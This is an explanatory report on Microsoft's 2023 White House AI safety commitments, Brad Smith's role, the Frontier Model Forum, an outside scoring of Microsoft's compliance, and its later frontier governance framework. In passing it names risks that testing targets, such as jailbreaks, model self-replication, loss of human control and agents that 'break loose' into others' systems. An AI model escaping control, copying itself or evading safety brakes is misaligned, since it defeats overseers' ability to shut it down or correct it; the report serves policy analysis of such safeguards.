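# Brad Smith, Microsoft's 2023 White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

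## Brad Smith's part in the announcements of July 2023

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, spoke publicly for the company in July 2023 as it made three sets of promises about AI safety. On 21 July Microsoft and six other companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust (the "shared commitments"). Microsoft also published its own fourteen-point list, which restates some of the shared commitments and adds others. On 26 July Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

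Satya Nadella runs Microsoft as chairman and chief executive, but Smith, a lawyer by background, has a standing role in its work on AI safety. In his blog post of 21 July, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, he names Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, as the colleague "with whom I co-sponsor our responsible AI program". The promises he presented in July were therefore partly about a programme he sponsored. In *Governing AI*, a talk he gave in Washington in May 2023, Smith said the programme consisted of a corporate standard for engineers, training and testing to go with it, and internal audits of whether teams complied. He also said that more than 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI.

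### From the May meeting to the Forum

The July announcements followed from a meeting on 4 May 2023 between Vice President Kamala Harris, senior officials and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nadella represented Microsoft, and Smith is not among the fourteen participants listed in the White House (2023) readout. The group discussed openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate them and protection against attack. The executives agreed to keep engaging with the administration but did not yet commit to any specific action.

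On 25 May Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, a policy paper with a five-point plan that included licences for the most powerful models. Presenting it that day, Smith said that Microsoft had developed commitments "in response to the meeting at the White House a few weeks ago", and he announced some of them. Microsoft would apply the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), across all its services and publish a transparency report every year. Both promises reappear in Microsoft's own list in July, so at least part of that list predates the President's announcement by two months.

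Microsoft's list of commitments (Microsoft, 2023) is dated 19 July and marked "For public release". Smith's post of 21 July links to it, and Microsoft cited it with the date 21 July when it later answered questions from the British government. Microsoft most likely finished the document on the 19th and held it for the White House event.

That event took place in the Roosevelt Room on the afternoon of 21 July. The attendance list that the White House sent to reporters, preserved by David Smith of *The Guardian* (2023), in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*, has one name for each company:

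- Brad Smith for Microsoft
- Kent Walker for Google
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Mustafa Suleyman for Inflection AI
- Nick Clegg for Meta
- Greg Brockman for OpenAI
- Adam Selipsky for Amazon Web Services

Google and Microsoft had sent their chief executives in May, but in July Google sent its president of global affairs and Microsoft sent Smith. President Biden spoke for about five and a half minutes and left without taking questions. The White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains only his words and ends with him mentioning that the executives were about to go to another meeting.

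The Forum followed five days later. In the second of the fourteen points on Microsoft's list, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company Alphabet had already committed to working with federal agencies to "identify or establish a focused forum" on safety standards. Eight more companies joined the shared commitments in September 2023, and Apple did so in July 2024.

### Frontier models, red-teaming and model weights

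In the July documents, a *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model more capable than the most advanced existing ones. This is close to the definition in the Forum's launch announcement, published by Anthropic (2023) and the other founders, which describes large-scale models that exceed the best current capabilities and "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the shared commitments, uses examples to define the frontier. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Taken literally, this excludes every model on the market on the day the companies signed. Microsoft's own list mostly uses "highly capable models" and sets no threshold.

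*Red-teaming* means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where a team plays the attacker. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's briefing, describes it as simulating attacks or misuse to work out how to prevent them. A tester might try to get the model's help with building a weapon, or check whether the model can copy itself to another machine. The shared commitments call for testing by both the company's own staff and outsiders.

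*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of computing, but the result is a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model. In its list, Microsoft calls it "currently trivial" to move weights across borders. Under the shared commitments, companies treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and limit access to the staff who need it.

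### What "voluntary" meant

The shared commitments are not enforceable and create no new regulation, as VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* noted on their release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues that scores the signatories on their public conduct, adds that voluntary measures carry no penalties for companies that ignore them, and that the White House set up no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it.

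The commitments carry no penalty of their own, but a company that breaks a public promise could in principle face the Federal Trade Commission under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. The risk is real but indirect. The commission would have to choose to bring a case, and several of the commitments are so loosely worded that a breach would be hard to show.

According to the White House text, the companies intend their promises to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text sets no end date and doesn't specify which government's regulations would count or who would decide whether they cover the same issues. The administration presented the arrangement as a stopgap, and in September 2023 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence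 Companies* (2023) called it a "bridge to government action". Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, had explained the hurry in a podcast interview quoted by Gulf News, saying that regulation can be slow and that "here we cannot afford to wait a year or two".

The first government measure to follow the commitments was Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Wang and colleagues note that the rescission did not undo the companies' commitments. The commitments came before the order and had no legal basis in it or in any other law. By their own terms, they continue until comparable regulation arrives.

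Three years later, Washington was still relying on voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 Microsoft was among the companies that reviewed a draft of a voluntary White House framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the details. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the threshold for which models the underlying executive order covers is classified. The 2023 commitments look better in one respect, because anyone could read them and outsiders could at least try to hold the companies to the text.

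It is less clear how much the companies had to change. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that a White House official told reporters on a briefing call that the commitments would alter the status quo "in some cases". This implies that in other cases the companies were already doing what they promised. WilmerHale notes that many AI companies already practised red-teaming before July.

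### What Smith said, and what Microsoft said

Smith's post of 21 July is short and warm. It opens by announcing that Microsoft endorses all of the commitments "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration". Smith writes that by moving quickly, the White House has created a foundation "to help ensure the promise of AI stays ahead of its risks". Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* quoted that line the same day. He presents Microsoft's additional promises as a way to put the same principles into practice.

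The post's only real argument, made at the end, is for early codes of conduct. Smith writes that setting rules of behaviour while the technology is young will help make it safe and trustworthy, and will also let people get more good out of it. He doesn't explain why in the post, but he gave some of his reasoning in his May talk. A decade earlier, he said there, people had been enthusiastic about social media as a tool for democracy, and within a few years it had become a means of attacking democracy. "We're 10 years older, we need to be 10 years wiser," he said. Biden drew the same comparison in the Roosevelt Room. This is a good argument for having rules early, but it leaves open whether the companies or the government should write them.

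In his statement for the Forum on 26 July, Smith said that the companies that build AI are responsible for keeping it safe, secure and "under human control". He called the Forum a vital step in bringing the technology sector together so that AI "benefits all of humanity".

The press sometimes failed to distinguish Smith from Microsoft. An Associated Press story in Claims Journal (2023) reported that Smith had said in his blog post that Microsoft's extra commitments included support for a "licensing regime for highly capable models". That phrase is not in the post. It comes from a list the post links to, where the subject of every promise is "Microsoft" or "we" and Smith's name does not appear. Only the May talk and the promises he made in it, his presence at the White House on 21 July, the post of that day and the statement of 26 July can safely be attributed to Smith personally. The fourteen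 points are the company's, although he introduced them to the public and may have done much to shape them.

The same caution applies to the shared commitments, because no known reporting names the people who negotiated them for Microsoft. Slightly more is known about the government's side. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff, with leading the policy effort that produced the commitments, but the organisation was announcing that it had hired him, so it had reason to be generous. FedScoop reports that Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies in April 2023 and urged them to consider watermarking, meaning hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. Watermarking then became part of the shared commitments.

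Smith's account leaves it unclear who wrote the commitments. He says the administration "crafted" them, but also that the President brought the industry together "to hammer out concrete steps", which sounds like joint drafting. Later in the post he writes that it "takes a village" to draw up such promises and carry them out. He thanks Scott, and also thanks five other colleagues, Natasha Crampton, Sarah Bird, Eric Horvitz, Hanna Wallach and Ece Kamar, for their leadership in responsible AI. He does not say whether any of the five dealt with the White House. Given his job, Smith probably took some part in the talks, but that is an inference.

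### Responsible to whom, and checked by whom

Smith's Forum statement centred on the idea that the makers of AI are responsible for its safety, which the Biden administration was already saying. Biden had told the chief executives in May that companies have a "fundamental responsibility" to make sure their products are safe before release. Zients told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), that American companies lead the world in innovation and have "an equal responsibility" to make their products safe, secure and trustworthy. The statement's point about human control is more Microsoft's own. In May Smith had explained what such control would require for AI that runs critical infrastructure. For a power grid, for example, both the grid's operator and the data centre running the model must be able to slow the model down or turn it off. The shared commitments include testing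 whether a model can control physical systems, but they don't promise an off switch.

Biden said the commitments would help the industry fulfil its "fundamental obligation to Americans". Smith named humanity as the beneficiary, but no one who could hold Microsoft to account. A company also has duties to its shareholders and customers, and these can conflict with its responsibility for safety. When a safety test threatens to delay a product, "we are responsible" does not settle whose interest comes first.

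The statement also doesn't specify who will check that the companies comply. The shared commitments partly address this by requiring companies to use outside experts for red-teaming and to publish reports on major new models, but the companies pick the experts and write the reports. On the first day, the Associated Press reported in a story that ran as Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow ...* (2023) that some of the commitments call for third-party oversight without detailing who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said in the same story that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more positive. In comments that CNAS (2023) published, he called the commitments a valuable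 first step but said they had to lead to binding regulation.

Smith had said much the same two months earlier. In the May talk he described Microsoft's internal standard and audits and then said, "that's not enough". He said that no company should be above the law and that the most powerful models should need a licence from a new government agency, followed by monitoring and reporting. That clearly answered both questions, because companies would be accountable to the law and a regulator would check them. He left this out of his two-sentence statement of 26 July, perhaps only because launch quotations rarely include regulatory detail. But the agency did not exist, and neither Smith nor Microsoft could create it. Until Congress did, Microsoft would largely define and check for itself the responsibility he described in July.

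## The eight White House commitments and Microsoft's score

The text that Smith endorsed on 21 July 2023 is three pages long and groups its eight promises under safety, security and trust. In plain words, each company promised to:

1. red-team major new models, using both its own staff and outside experts
2. work toward sharing information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments
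3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and from disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. develop ways for people to tell whether sound or images came from AI
6. publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it falls short and what people should and shouldn't use it for
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
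8. support frontier AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer, and support AI education for students, workers and the public

Some of these promises are much more precise than others. The White House text names five areas that red-teaming should cover: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal harms such as bias. On societal risks, companies "commit generally" to aims such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", with no indication of what would count as meeting them.

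*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that the commitments include red-teaming but do not explain how the results should inform the decision to release a model. They also don't specify whether senior staff must see the results before that decision, or whether outside experts will get to test the final version of a model rather than only an earlier one. A company could arguably keep all eight commitments while releasing a model in which it had found and reported a serious danger.

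### Which models the promises cover

*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the commitments as forward-looking because the scope clause excludes GPT-4 and every other model released by July 2023. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, objected to this, pointing out that the systems already available were doing harm, according to Help Net Security's *US companies commit to safe, transparent AI development* (2023).

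The clause applies only "where commitments mention particular models". The promises on red-teaming, weights, bug reporting, marking AI content and public reports all refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The promises on information sharing, societal-risk research and addressing society's challenges have no such limit, so on a plain reading they bound Microsoft from the first day, whatever models it released.

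The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the eight more companies that signed in September 2023, changed which models the model-specific promises cover. The July version covers a new model only if it is more powerful than the whole industry's frontier of July 2023, while the September version covers any model more powerful than the signing company's own previous best. Microsoft's own models trailed OpenAI's, so a new one could beat the company's previous best without beating the July 2023 frontier. However, Microsoft signed the July version, and it is not clear that the September wording binds it.

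### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

In the most detailed outside check, a paper by Wang and colleagues, the researchers scored all 16 companies that eventually signed. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test based on a phrase from the White House text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

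The researchers gathered each company's main documents by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for more. Two of the four researchers independently judged all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each judgement. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest by discussion. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, which is a little generous because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

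OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta tied at 66.7%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3%. The paper's results section gives a mean of 53.3%.

Microsoft's score works out as follows, using the indicator table in the full version of the paper by Wang and colleagues:

| Commitment | Microsoft's points | Indicators missed |
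|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 1 of 3 | External red-teaming; coverage of all the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | Sharing with government |
| Weight security | 2 of 3 | Insider threat detection |
| Bug reporting | 2 of 2 | None |
| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 | None |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Safety evaluations; societal risks |
| Societal-risk research | 3 of 4 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
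| Society's challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 22 of 30 | 8 |

Microsoft's score of 73.3% doesn't depend much on how the study weights the commitments. Public reporting is worth seven points and bug reporting only two, but Microsoft would score 73.5% if all eight commitments counted equally.

### The eight missed indicators

Five of Microsoft's eight misses are on indicators that at most two companies met:

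- **Sharing with government.** Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned this point. Both had signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. Microsoft sells services to the federal government, but the scorers found no account of what information it provides in those sales, and no separate channel for information about its own models.
- **Insider threat detection.** Only Anthropic described a programme for catching staff who might steal or leak a model. Microsoft described none for its Phi models or its AI services.
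- **Coverage of all the listed risks.** OpenAI and Anthropic earned this one. The scorers judged Microsoft on PyRIT, its red-teaming framework, which covers a broad range of risks but leaves out model autonomy and self-replication.
- **Empowering trust and safety teams.** Google and Inflection earned the point. Microsoft had a responsible AI council, but the scorers found no evidence that it had given a trust and safety team the resources or authority to act.
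- **Helping citizens understand AI.** No company succeeded here. Microsoft had hosted a series in which Trevor Noah discussed how AI might address global problems, and the scorers rejected it as a one-off.

The other three misses reflect worse on Microsoft, because at least four companies met each indicator. On external red-teaming, Microsoft reported that it was building the capacity but did not make clear whether outside experts had tested its models. Nvidia and Scale AI earned the point just by taking part in a public red-teaming contest. On safety evaluations, the technical report for Microsoft's model Phi-4 gave some results but none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. On societal risks, such as the model's effects on fairness and bias, the scorers found no relevant evidence.

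Microsoft's miss on safety evaluations is open to dispute. Under the White House commitments, companies agreed to report "the safety evaluations conducted", including in areas such as dangerous capabilities. Microsoft published evaluations of Phi-4, but the scorers marked the company down because their criteria require evaluations of severe risks. That is a reasonable reading of the commitment's purpose, but it is stricter than the wording.

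Microsoft may have lost the trust and safety point partly because of its terminology. The criteria require a company to mention a trust and safety team explicitly, and OpenAI lost the same point because its documents about a Safety and Security Committee did not mention one. Microsoft calls this kind of work "responsible AI" and had hundreds of people doing it by May 2023. However, the number of staff does not show that they can stop or change a product, which is the more important part of the test.

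### How far the score can be trusted

The method's main weakness is that it counts a lack of public disclosure as failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof that they kept their commitments. They also accept that a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Microsoft may well run an insider threat programme that covers its models, and the zero means only that the scorers found no description of one. This does not excuse the missing material on safety evaluations and societal risks, which Microsoft promised to publish.

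A second difficulty is the choice of model. For indicators about a particular model, the scorers looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024, and for Microsoft they chose Phi-4. Phi-4 is a small language model, but Microsoft's products ran largely on OpenAI's models. A customer who wanted to know the risks of the model behind a Microsoft product would often have needed OpenAI's report, which counted towards OpenAI's score.

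The scorers looked beyond Phi-4, which the paper lists as Microsoft's flagship. They based Microsoft's bug-reporting points partly on a bounty for Copilot, its AI assistant, and one of its points for marking AI content on a tool that checks images made with OpenAI's DALL-E through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft would have received all four content-marking points anyway, because companies whose flagship models produce no sound or images got them automatically. The bug-reporting points are more open to question, because the study's criteria require a bounty that covers the flagship model or system, and Copilot is not the listed flagship.

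Phi-4 may also fall outside the July 2023 commitments altogether. If it was not "overall more powerful" than GPT-4 and the other models then on the market, the promises on red-teaming, weights and public reporting did not apply to it. Five of the eight missed indicators belong to those three promises. In that case, Microsoft broke no promise by leaving biological risks out of its Phi-4 report, but it also could not claim much credit for publishing the report. Phi-4 would be much easier to include under the September wording.

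Microsoft and OpenAI both signed the commitments, but the text does not assign responsibility when one signatory builds a model and another sells it inside its products. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to each company's place in the supply chain. Under that approach, Microsoft would have made separate promises as a developer of small models and as a distributor of much larger ones.

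Some of the errors probably favour Microsoft. Six of its 22 points rest on a single document, Microsoft's own account of its safety policies. It prepared this for the British government's AI summit in October 2023, more than a year before the cut-off. Three more points rest on its membership of industry or government bodies, mainly the Forum. The scorers also chose to reward any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even where a company's other behaviour contradicted it.

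The internal red-teaming point also looks generous. The criteria require testing for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. In the full version, Wang and colleagues justify Microsoft's point by saying that its AI Red Team looks for safety and security vulnerabilities in its latest generative models. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises but got no point, because the scorers saw no evidence that they covered the required areas.

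Microsoft's exact rank means little, because Google finished only one point ahead of it and OpenAI three, while the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. Its lead over the average signatory, roughly six points out of 30, is more reliable. Its scores on individual commitments are more informative than the total. Microsoft did best on bug bounties and content marking, which fit easily into a large software company's existing business, and worst on red-teaming, the commitment most directly concerned with dangerous models.

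### The reviews of July 2024

Two journalistic reviews, published a year after the signing, reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* relies largely on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies for the website AI Lab Watch. He said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. According to the article, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate, although the White House text names that ability. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. The article includes no reply from Microsoft.

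Wang and colleagues found the same gap in Microsoft's published material at the end of 2024. Their agreement with the article is useful but not conclusive, since neither could have seen private tests. If Microsoft was running such tests, it had five months after the article was published to mention them.

The two assessments differ on bug bounties. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft two points out of two, but Transformer reports that the bounty programmes of Microsoft, Google and Meta excluded cases where a user gets the model to help with misuse, as well as jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman thought that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied, because the commitment's wording is so vague. But the White House text gives "unsafe behaviors" as its example of the weaknesses that a bounty should uncover, and a successful jailbreak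 is an obvious case. Microsoft's full score shows that it had a bounty for AI products, but overstates how much of the problem the bounty covered.

For the other review, published in *MIT Technology Review*, Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment. Microsoft and five others replied, but Inflection did not. As Wang and colleagues summarise her article, she found evidence of progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research. She found less on information sharing, bug reporting by outsiders and public reporting. Her evidence was mostly the companies' brief accounts of themselves, with comments from outside researchers, so her review is a weaker test than the later scoring.

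Outside experts were unimpressed that year. Merve Hickok, a lecturer quoted in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, saw "some good practices" in how the companies handled their own products but thought these practices were far from good governance or the protection of rights at large. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, the public did not know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for. This criticism is fair to Microsoft's record on outside testing, since the scorers could not establish whether any had taken place.

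### Steps since the scoring

The study excludes anything Microsoft published after 2024, and the company has since acted on at least one of the indicators it missed. In May 2026 it reached testing agreements with the US and British government institutes that evaluate AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government through a similar arrangement, so Microsoft would probably earn it too if the agreements give the institutes non-public information about its own models. Access only to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud would not be enough, because the scorers had already distinguished those models from Microsoft's own.

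Microsoft could also earn the point for external red-teaming by working with outside testers through the External Red Team Alliance. Under the study's criteria, it would have to describe what the outside experts did in a structured exercise separate from its internal testing and bug bounties. With both points, Microsoft would reach 24 of 30, equal to Anthropic's 2024 score. It would still have to test for self-replication to earn the point for covering every listed risk, and publish its findings on severe risks and societal harms to earn the two missing points on public reporting.

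## The additional commitments Microsoft published

Eight of the fourteen points on Microsoft's own list have no close counterpart among the shared commitments. The other six address the same topics as the White House text, usually in more detail.

| Kind of promise | Points on Microsoft's own list |
|---|---|
| Overlaps with the shared commitments | Red-teaming (1), a joint safety forum (2), marking AI-generated content (3), cybersecurity (6), exchanging information about threats (7), explaining AI systems to users (10) |
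| Additional, about Microsoft's own conduct | The NIST framework (4), safety practices for high-risk models (5), access for academic researchers (11), a national research pilot (12), an annual transparency report (13) |
| Additional, in support of government action | A licensing regime (8), "know your customer" duties (9), a public registry of high-risk systems (14) |

Smith, however, counted cybersecurity among the additional promises in his 21 July post for Microsoft. He had some reason to, because Microsoft's security commitments were more specific than the White House's. Microsoft promised to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit "where applicable", and to watch for data theft by insiders as well as outsiders. The promise about insiders makes Microsoft's missed indicator on insider threats more awkward.

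### The annual report and the NIST framework

Microsoft promised a yearly report on how its AI governance works, with case studies. It published the first edition in May 2024, covering 2023, and the second in June 2025, covering 2024. The third, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), mainly covers July 2025 to June 2026. In those twelve months the company carried out more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", its label for high-impact uses of AI, and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. It also rewrote its internal standard for responsible AI. In 2025 its AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations.

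Microsoft has therefore kept this promise, at least in form. Nearly 2,500 product reviews a year is about ten every working day, which could mean thorough coverage or quick approvals, but the total does not show how many releases Microsoft changed, delayed or stopped.

Microsoft promised to apply the NIST framework across the company and to attest in its customer contracts that it was doing so. There is public evidence that it applies the framework, since its 2026 report describes its process under NIST's four headings of governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The attestation is much harder to check, because outsiders cannot read most customer contracts. Even a contract that includes the attestation gives the customer only Microsoft's word, since NIST does not certify companies against the framework.

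In the same document, Microsoft urged the government to require this kind of self-attestation from suppliers of AI used in critical decisions. This rule would have made federal sales depend on a step Microsoft was already prepared to take.

Two promises concerned researchers outside the company. Microsoft said it would work with the National Science Foundation to "explore" joining a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give academics computing power, data and models. That committed it to little more than talks, but when the foundation launched the pilot in January 2024, Microsoft joined as a private partner and pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Microsoft also promised to spend more on programmes that give academics access to its own models and to OpenAI's. It didn't say how much it was already spending, so nobody outside the company can measure the increase.

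### Safety plans and outside testers

The most demanding promises on the list apply to highly capable models that Microsoft trains itself. Before training begins, Microsoft will write a safety plan for controlling risks throughout training. Before release, it will have one or more outside experts red-team the model, including for dangerous capabilities, and will share a summary with "key stakeholders". For OpenAI's models sold through its cloud, Microsoft promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results.

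Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025 and revised in February 2026, is the best public evidence of how the company now handles such models. It grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate pledge that Microsoft and fifteen other developers made in May 2024.

Under the framework, Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning. It does this during pre-training, the long first phase of training, and again after pre-training, after later training and before deployment. It then repeats the screening at least every six months. A model that shows frontier-level ability goes on to a deeper assessment, which looks for five dangers:

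- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research
- loss of human control
- manipulation of people at scale

Microsoft has written criteria for rating risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy as low, medium, high or critical. A model is a medium risk if it gives an expert with a PhD some help in developing a known biological threat, and a high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with only a general scientific education. Microsoft must bring a high or critical risk down to medium or low before release. If it cannot, it promises to pause development and deployment, which is a stronger commitment than any on its 2023 list.

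However, the framework contains no model-specific safety plan written before training. The earliest check on a model comes during pre-training. Microsoft does work out in advance how someone might misuse each dangerous capability, but this work is not specific to any one model. Microsoft may write model-specific plans internally, but it never promised to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

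The framework's commitment to outside testing is weaker than the 2023 promise. Microsoft now says it engages qualified third parties "in ways that are appropriate to the risk profile of the model". They sometimes test the model themselves and sometimes only review Microsoft's tests. Microsoft experts independent of the team that built the model decide whether to involve them. The experts make this decision only during the deeper assessment, which many models never reach. Microsoft could therefore release a highly capable model without outside red-teaming and still comply with its framework, though this would break its 2023 promise.

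Microsoft missed the indicator on external red-teaming, but that doesn't establish whether it has done any. Microsoft now says it will disclose the role of third parties "where applicable", which should make future releases easier for outsiders to check.

The 2026 revision also changed which models the framework covers. Microsoft now screens any model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens another company's model if it retrains that model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft sells with little change would usually fall outside this second rule. The legal definitions give Microsoft less room to decide what counts as "highly capable", a term it left undefined in 2023.

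Under the framework, Microsoft executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision to approve or reject each recommendation to deploy, and no outside body has a veto.

### Safety brakes

Microsoft promised to build "safety brakes" into any system it develops in which a highly capable model controls critical infrastructure. Smith had described this kind of off switch in May 2023. The system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate if it starts to behave in unintended ways.

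The promise applies only if Microsoft builds such a system, and if it builds one for a private operator, the public may never see how the brake works. A brake is also useful only if the model cannot get around it. In the 2026 framework, Microsoft defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It has set no risk levels for this danger and says it is still researching how to test for it before deployment.

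### Licences, customer checks and a registry

In its other additional commitments, Microsoft promised to support new rules. The most ambitious of these was the licensing regime. A new regulator would first decide which models need a licence. It could set the threshold by compute (the amount of calculation used in training) or by capability (what the model can do). Compute is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount, so a fixed limit goes out of date. Microsoft thought a capability threshold would probably last longer.

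Developers above the threshold would have to notify the regulator before large training runs and assess their models for dangerous capabilities. Internal and external experts would test each model at several points before release. The developer would then limit access according to the risk and keep monitoring the model in use.

Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres where developers train and run these models. An operator would need to show good cybersecurity and physical security, and possibly compliance with export controls. The reason for licensing data centres is that a training run occupying a large one is much harder to hide than a set of files. Operators might report any use of computing power large enough to suggest such a run, and the regulator could then check whether the customer had a licence.

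Microsoft proposed rules for AI, called KY3C, similar to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. Developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud their models run on, and the company that deals directly with a customer would have to know that customer in sensitive cases. Labels would let the public identify AI-generated content.

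The registry would be a federal website listing high-risk AI systems. Each entry would explain in plain language where an organisation uses the system and what it has done to protect people's safety and rights. Microsoft pointed to Amsterdam's public register of algorithms as a model.

### What counts as supporting a law

Congress has not created the licensing regime, but that alone is no reason to blame Microsoft. A promise to "support" a law is hard to break because, read loosely, one favourable speech fulfils it. A stricter reading would require Microsoft to back particular bills, accept rules that cost it money and stay out of campaigns against similar proposals. Outsiders can check only some of this. Federal lobbying disclosures identify the bills a company lobbied on, but the company does not have to disclose which side it took.

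Smith began well by the stricter standard, but his later record is more mixed. In September 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he welcomed a bipartisan framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licences for advanced AI.

In November 2024 Smith and Nadella issued a joint statement with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had campaigned against AI regulation. The four argued that AI laws should target people who misuse the technology and should avoid new barriers to starting and growing companies. The statement shows at least that Smith's emphasis had changed since Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposal, because a licence to build a model is a barrier to entry and applies before any misuse. It does not strictly contradict that proposal, since Microsoft had said that licences should apply only to a small number of very advanced models.

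Smith's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 fits the same pattern. The hearing was about competition with China, and he focused on faster permits for electricity infrastructure, worker training and export rules that would let American companies sell AI abroad. His testimony did little to advance licensing, though it did not oppose it.

By July 2026, Smith was calling Washington's approach "regulation without transparent or complete rules", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*. His complaint followed abrupt export-control moves affecting Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stan (2026) in *Brad Smith*. It is consistent with what Microsoft proposed in 2023. Under a licensing law, developers would know which models the rules covered and what they had to do before release, which they don't know when officials act case by case.

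In October he went much further. In a BBC interview he said that AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety" and that a washing machine was subject to more safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, sets out the three measures he proposed:

- **Safety brakes.** Any AI system that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices should have one, both at the company running the model and in the cloud beneath it. He had been making this argument since 2023, when he compared the idea to the emergency brake on a school bus in an interview reported by Fortune (2023).
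- **Incident reports.** Companies should have a legal duty to report when AI agents "break loose" and get into other people's systems, and to tell the victims.
- **Government sign-off.** Smith called this the most important measure. Government evaluators would approve frontier models before release, much as inspectors certify passenger aircraft.

Government sign-off would work partly like a licence, because a developer could not release a frontier model without official approval. It would also take the final decision away from company executives, such as those who approve releases under Microsoft's own framework. The three measures are narrower than the 2023 plan because they do not include advance notice of training runs or licences for data centres. The reporting duty is new and responds to a recent problem. AFP's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety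 Standards* (2026) links growing pressure for regulation to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

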